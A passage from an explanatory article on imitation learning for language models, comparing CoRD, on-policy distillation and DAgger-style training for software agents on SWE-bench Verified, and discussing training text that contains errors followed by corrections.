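In the main tests, with six learners of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, CoRD raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.0 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. One of the learners, when trained for twice as many steps with the ordinary method, still did worse than with CoRD. Training responses were at most 320 tokens long, so results may differ for long chains of reasoning. CoRD also needs the demonstrator's probabilities while the learner is writing, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation can score a finished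 response in one pass, which takes less compute.

Chen and colleagues also let the demonstrator choose tokens at random positions, about as often as CoRD intervened. This resembles DAgger's random mixing of demonstrator and learner. Random intervention did little better than ordinary on-policy distillation for the smaller learner and slightly worse for the larger one, so it matters where the demonstrator intervenes.

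### DAgger for software agents

A software agent may take dozens of turns to fix a bug, searching files, editing code and running tests. A wrong decision early on can spoil the rest of the run. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to this setting. The state is the whole interaction so far, and the action is a turn that may include both reasoning and a command.

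The learners were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the demonstrator was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for programming. Training had five rounds of 512 tasks each. At each turn, the demonstrator had a 100% chance of acting in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the other three. Otherwise, the learner acted. As in the original DAgger, the demonstrator labelled every turn. The researchers discarded runs that did not end in a valid submission, then trained the learner on the remaining labels with the usual logarithmic loss.

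In a second version, modelled on AggreVaTe, the learner acted alone for up to 40 turns, and then the demonstrator finished the run. The learner trained on the demonstrator's actions, not on estimated costs as in the original AggreVaTe.

The researchers compared both versions with three other methods. Behaviour cloning used 684 successful runs by the demonstrator, and on-policy distillation scored runs in which only the learner acted. Reinforcement learning used test results as its reward and trained on a smaller set of 293 tasks, which makes that comparison less exact. The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The researchers used 466 of them because they could not run the other 34.

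| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe version | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger version | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With 466 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so neither of the DAgger version's leads over on-policy distillation (3.9 and 3.6 points) is conclusive on its own. Finding a lead at both sizes is still encouraging.

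Li and colleagues also measured the reverse KL divergence between the 4-billion-parameter learner and the demonstrator on the learner's own runs. With behaviour cloning, which trains on the demonstrator's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. The further training had made the learner less like the demonstrator in the states the learner itself reached. With the DAgger version, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

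The states in this experiment are still far from those the learner would reach on its own. The demonstrator took at least 60% of the turns on average, whereas DAgger's guarantee requires the demonstrator's share to approach zero. At a 60% share, the learner has only about a 1% chance of taking five given turns in a row. The procedure is therefore closer to noise injection than to DAgger, with the learner's mistakes as the noise.

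The DAgger version may have an advantage when the learner is weak. In on-policy distillation the learner acts alone, and many of a weak learner's early runs fail before they reach the later stages of a task. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller learner solved 20% of a fixed set of 100 tasks with the DAgger version and 13% with on-policy distillation. The DAgger version also needs only the demonstrator's text, not its probabilities, so the demonstrator can be a commercial model whose probabilities are unavailable.

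### Training text with errors and corrections

Exploratory demonstrations also have a counterpart in text. The simplest version would replace some tokens at random, as an epsilon-greedy policy does with actions. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an ε of 0.1, any particular wrong token has only a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen at each position. Most random tokens produce nonsense that a learner would never write, so practicing recovery from them helps little.

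A test by Chen and colleagues supports this. Whenever their method rejected a learner's token, they replaced it with a uniformly random one. The demonstrator still supplied correct probabilities in every state, but the learners improved less on the demonstrator's states than with ordinary on-policy distillation. For the 4-billion-parameter learner, the divergence on its own states grew by 9.8%.

It makes more sense to train on text that includes mistakes a writer might plausibly make, each followed by a correction. In 2024, Tian Ye and colleagues trained language models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems whose solutions contained such mistakes and corrections. These models reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text.

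This kind of text could also weaken the effect that Sinha and colleagues observed. If corrections usually follow errors in the training text, a correction becomes the most likely continuation after an error. But a learner that copies everything may also learn to make the errors. A developer can prevent this by keeping the wrong step in the input but leaving it out of the training loss, much as noise injection does.

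Invented mistakes may still differ from the ones a particular learner makes, just as staged robot failures may differ from real ones. Training the software agent with AggreVaTe avoids this because the learner makes the mistakes and the demonstrator continues from them. The learner trains only on the demonstrator's actions, so its own mistakes appear in the text but never as labels. The share of tasks solved was 1.6 points higher than with behaviour cloning for the smaller learner and 3.9 points higher for the larger one.
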